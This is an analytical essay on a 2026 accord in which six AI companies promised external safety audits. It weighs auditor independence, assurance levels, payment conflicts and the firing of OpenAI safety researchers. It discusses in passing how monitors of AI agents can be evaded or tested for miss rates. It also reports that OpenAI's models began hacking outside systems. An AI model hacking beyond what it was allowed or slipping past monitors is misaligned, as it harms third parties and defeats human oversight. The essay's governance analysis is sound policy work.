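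In 2023, AI companies began making an earlier set of voluntary promises to the White House. Researchers later used information about the companies' practices to score them on eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Anthropic, Google and Meta each scored at least 60%, but on five of the eight commitments at least one company scored zero. A low score may reflect poor disclosure more than a broken promise, but poor disclosure also makes it harder to hold a company to its word.

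### Who chooses the auditor, and who reads the report

Each company will hire its own auditor, and presumably pay it. The accord doesn't define "independent", limit how long an auditor may serve, or stop a company from replacing one that reports bad news. In Gujarat, when plants chose and paid their pollution auditors, the auditors falsely reported many violations as compliance.

The auditor reports to the board committee, and the companies did not promise to publish anything or to send the findings to the government. Yet the signatories declared that the four layers "will give each company, its customers, and the public confidence" that the technology is working as intended. A customer who can't see the report will know only that the company has an auditor. If all goes to plan, every signatory will have one by January, so having an auditor can't help a customer tell a careful signatory from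 a careless one.

In the declaration, the signatories also predict that the audits will increase confidence, although nobody has carried one out. They don't mention that customers ought to lose confidence in a company if an auditor finds that its controls don't work. O'Neill wanted audits to reveal untrustworthiness as well as trustworthiness.

Company leaders also emphasized public confidence at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Nvidia's Jensen Huang put it better: "Safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Wanting the public's confidence is no sign of bad faith, since a company with good controls would want it too. But people can respond to safety only if they can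 see it, and the accord gives them no way to do so.

There are good reasons to keep a full audit report private. It might describe a security hole that the company has not yet fixed, and staff may talk more openly if their words won't be published. The company could still publish a summary with the auditor's name, the questions it examined and its conclusion.

The board committee might be the most useful layer. In listed American companies, a committee of independent directors hires the outside financial auditor and sets its pay, which gives the auditor some protection from the managers whose accounts it checks. The accord would allow the AI companies to give their new committees the same power over the safety auditor, but doesn't require it. This arrangement would still leave some conflict of interest, because directors also want the company to do well.

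### Controls that work "as intended"

Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This is very close to the kind of audit Michael Power complained about, which examines an organization's system for checking itself. Suppose a company decides that a monitor should scan one in ten of its AI agents' working sessions. If the auditor confirms that it does, the company passes, even though nobody looks at the other nine.

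A more ambitious auditor could read the same words as a reason to try to get misbehavior past a monitor, since the monitor's purpose is to catch it. A METR researcher did this at Anthropic. Like covert tests at airport checkpoints, such an audit could measure a miss rate. Both kinds of audit would satisfy the accord. The White House's December statement adds a third possibility, because it describes the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety", which is broader than checking controls.

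The companies will also write the standards. Each sets its own minimum for internal controls, and the six agreed to meet regularly to work out shared standards and best practices. They should be involved because they know their models best, but a group of competitors is likely to settle on standards that all of them can already meet.

The accord's supporters and critics mostly agree on its contents. Basu describes it as industry self-regulation, adopted in response to an alarming run of safety failures. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the framework a positive step in many ways but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). They differ more over what should come next. Trump's adviser David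 Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu reads as a claim that the job was done. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start".

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had already proposed a much more detailed plan for auditing AI companies. Outside experts with access to confidential information would verify what developers claim about safety and security. They would examine the whole company, including its information security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally, because a test of one model can miss a danger that comes from how the company handles it.

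The paper has nearly 50 authors, several of whom work for organizations that test AI, including METR and Apollo Research. These organizations could benefit from a larger market for audits. The authors also include independent academics, and not every author endorses every claim.

The proposal grades audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. There are four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

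At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice, so many of today's outside tests would fall below it. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, which relied heavily on information from Anthropic, was probably near this level.

At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company. For example, an auditor who could read the training records would not have had to rely on Anthropic to correct the wrong answer it gave METR about how it had trained Opus 4.

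At AAL-3, auditors would take even less for granted and look at the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks. They could probably catch many false statements, but a determined company might still deceive them about something important.

At AAL-4, auditors could rule out deception serious enough to matter to their conclusions. This standard is very demanding because auditors would need to know, for example, that the model they examined was the one the company runs, and that the company had not hidden another model or a second set of records.

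Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organizationally feasible, and called for research and pilot projects to change that. Unless the methods have improved a great deal since January, the auditors that the six companies hire in December will be unable to rule out serious deception, even if they are honest and well paid.

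The lower levels are still useful. Suppose an audit passes every sound company, catches 80% of the faults that a company has overlooked, and catches 10% of those that a company is deliberately hiding. A sound company is then five times as likely to pass as one that has overlooked a fault, but only about 1.1 times as likely to pass as one that is hiding a fault. Readers who trust the company's honesty therefore learn a lot from a pass, but those who doubt it, whom the companies most need to convince, learn almost nothing.

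### Which level could the accord support?

The accord sets no minimum assurance level, so a company could comply by giving its auditor a slide presentation and an afternoon of questions, which would fall well below AAL-1. The accord also allows a company to open its records for a thorough AAL-2 audit. METR's six-member team at Anthropic already has some of the access that AAL-2 would require, although its first published reviews covered only automated research.

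Under the accord's terms, AAL-1 is the highest level the companies are likely to reach, and some may not reach even that. All six were looking for auditors in the same four weeks between the December meeting and the hiring deadline. Outside testers had already said in July that they had too little time with new models. METR's pilot assessment of four developers in early 2026 did not include Nvidia or xAI, so those two may have less practice working with an outside evaluator.

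The bigger problem for the public is that all these audits will have the same name. Someone who reads that a company "has an external auditor" won't know whether the audit was a slide presentation or a serious investigation, and will have to assume something in between, as the buyer in the invented example did with tests A and B. A company that pays for a better audit therefore gets little credit for it.

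Assurance levels would help even if every audit stayed weak, because readers who saw "AAL-1" would know that the auditor had mostly taken the company's word. Brundage and colleagues want each report to follow a standard structure and give its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report, and everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. Some readers might take "level 1" for a mark of quality, so the summary would have to explain the level in plain words.

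### Paying the auditors

Brundage and colleagues recognize the danger of letting a company pay for its own audit. They would require auditors to disclose their financial ties. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait before starting their new jobs.

These measures are sensible, but they don't change how auditors are paid, so an auditor that discloses its dependence on one client still has that dependence. The proposal says only that people should urgently explore ways of paying auditors that reduce it. The six AI companies could set up a central pool like the one in the Gujarat experiment now. Randomly assigning auditors would be harder, because few organizations are qualified to audit a frontier developer, and a new auditor would need months to understand each company's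 systems. A neutral body could still choose the auditor for a term of several years, which would remove most of the incentive to please the client.

Auditors could also rely on donations, as METR does. But a company can still punish them by withdrawing access, so guaranteed access matters as much as independent funding, and the accord doesn't provide either.

Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors set their own measures and criteria instead of checking the ones a company has picked. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The accord leaves all of this to the contract between company and auditor, which the public may never see.

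### An auditor of auditors

Someone also has to check whether the auditors are any good. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. The AI nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on the nonprofit's standards. A separate accreditation program would certify auditors by grade and specialty.

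Accreditation shows that an auditor has the right staff and procedures, but not how often it misses a serious fault. Real audits will provide very little evidence of that. If six companies each commission one audit a year, that makes 30 audits in five years. Even if nothing went wrong after any of them, the rate of serious trouble following a pass could be as high as 10%, at 95% confidence. Trouble may also stay hidden, and a company with a serious fault may avoid trouble by luck.

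The oversight body would therefore have to create its own evidence. It could give auditors a model or a company's monitoring system with a planted flaw and record who noticed. It could also send a second team to repeat part of an audit. A good score would not prove much, but a bad one would be a strong reason to withdraw accreditation.

To supplement the new body, Brundage and colleagues ask companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of audit quality. They also suggest that governments require audits when buying AI, especially for health and defense, and require frontier companies to carry explicit insurance against AI risks. These measures could change what a company wants from its auditor. An insurer that pays for accidents can lose money when an auditor wrongly passes a company, so it has a reason to prefer strict auditors. This incentive works best for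 frequent, moderate losses, because an insurer can't learn much from catastrophes that have never happened and might not be able to pay for one.

### Findings that expire

An AI company may change a model, the software around it or its safeguards at any time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors write down the conditions under which a finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically once a key condition fails. The Nimrod's engineers needed such a rule when the air force added refueling equipment to the aircraft, which had flown safely without it.

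If every small update canceled the whole audit, though, no company would ever have a valid one. The proposal avoids this by checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and automated tools would continuously monitor the parts that change fastest.

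The rule works only if someone notices when a condition has failed. If a finding depends on a monitor covering all of a company's coding agents, and an engineer exempts one team, the company may be the only party that knows. Continuous monitoring would let an auditor see the exemption directly. Without it, the finding would lapse only if the company disclosed the change.

The accord doesn't say when audit results expire or require a second audit, so a company that hires an auditor in December 2026 could still cite the result years later, after replacing every model the auditor saw.

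### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees, who know which tests the company dropped and which warnings it ignored. An outsider may not know what to ask for until someone tells them. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors' access should include staff interviews.

On October 9, 2026, ten days after signing the accord, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

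The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, and the two accounts could both be partly true. A researcher whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still send it something he has no permission to share. A company can also enforce a real rule more harshly against people who have become inconvenient. To judge between the accounts, someone would need to know what the researchers shared, what the rules allowed, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches.

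A dismissal can discourage other employees from talking to the auditor, regardless of who is right. Suppose five people at a company know about a serious hidden fault, and each has an independent 30% chance of telling the auditor. The auditor has an 83% chance of hearing about it. If a colleague's dismissal cuts each person's chance to 10%, the auditor's chance falls to 41%. The audit would be much weaker, even though its methods hadn't changed and its report would look the same.

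The accord's second layer also has this weakness. Each company must have an internal team with the power to check its controls, but the team's members work for the managers they may have to contradict. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is correct, OpenAI already had people who could see the problem but lacked the authority to make anyone act.

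Companies need to protect secrets, including information that could help an attacker. They could reconcile this with auditing by writing down in advance what employees may tell the auditor, giving the auditor a confidential channel to staff, and letting the board committee review any dismissal that involves contact with an auditor. The accord doesn't include such rules, though the dispute over METR would at least have been easier to settle if OpenAI had had them.

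### Is a weak audit a good start?

Supporters of the accord can reasonably reply that every auditing system starts out imperfect. Companies that have never let an outsider in will have to work out contracts, secure rooms and rules for handling secrets, and auditors will learn where to look. If Congress later makes audits compulsory, it can draw on people who have done them. Brundage and colleagues also recommend starting at AAL-1, despite its obvious limits, and moving up. Waiting until AAL-4 is possible would leave the companies unchecked for years.

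Weak audits can also do harm if people take fewer precautions because of them. Suppose that 10% of AI products for hospitals are unsafe and that the hospitals' own trials catch half of these, so 5% of all products are unsafe and go undetected. An audit that catches one unsafe product in twenty would lower that figure to 4.75% if the hospitals continued their trials. If they all stopped their trials and relied on the audit, the figure would rise to 9.5%. In this example, the audit makes patients less safe on balance if more than about one hospital in twenty stops its trials.

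Lawmakers can relax in the same way. Mascellino notes that Trump has pushed back on calls for new AI safety rules, and opponents of legislation can now cite the accord. The clause about codifying the steps into law favors legislation, but it has no date and commits nobody to anything. The accord's audits could become the first draft of a law if Amodei's view of it prevails, but would become a reason not to pass one if Sacks's does.

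The earlier cases partly support both sides. Gujarat's worthless audits provided the framework for a better system, but that took about two decades and a team of economists with money for repeat measurements. Researchers found random numbers and missing data in New York City's thin bias audits because companies had to post the results. In both places, people outside the original arrangement could check the auditors' reports against other information.

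The accord gives outsiders no such way to examine its audits, which makes it a worse start than it needed to be. A weak audit can stay weak indefinitely when no outsider can examine it and perhaps embarrass someone into improving it. The companies could fix much of this themselves by naming their auditors and publishing the dates of each audit, its assurance level and a list of what the auditor asked to see but did not get. METR already publishes something like that list when Anthropic redacts its evidence. A company that did all this would reveal how limited its first audit was and might look worse than a rival that published nothing, which is a good reason for the task force to ask all six companies to do it at the same time.
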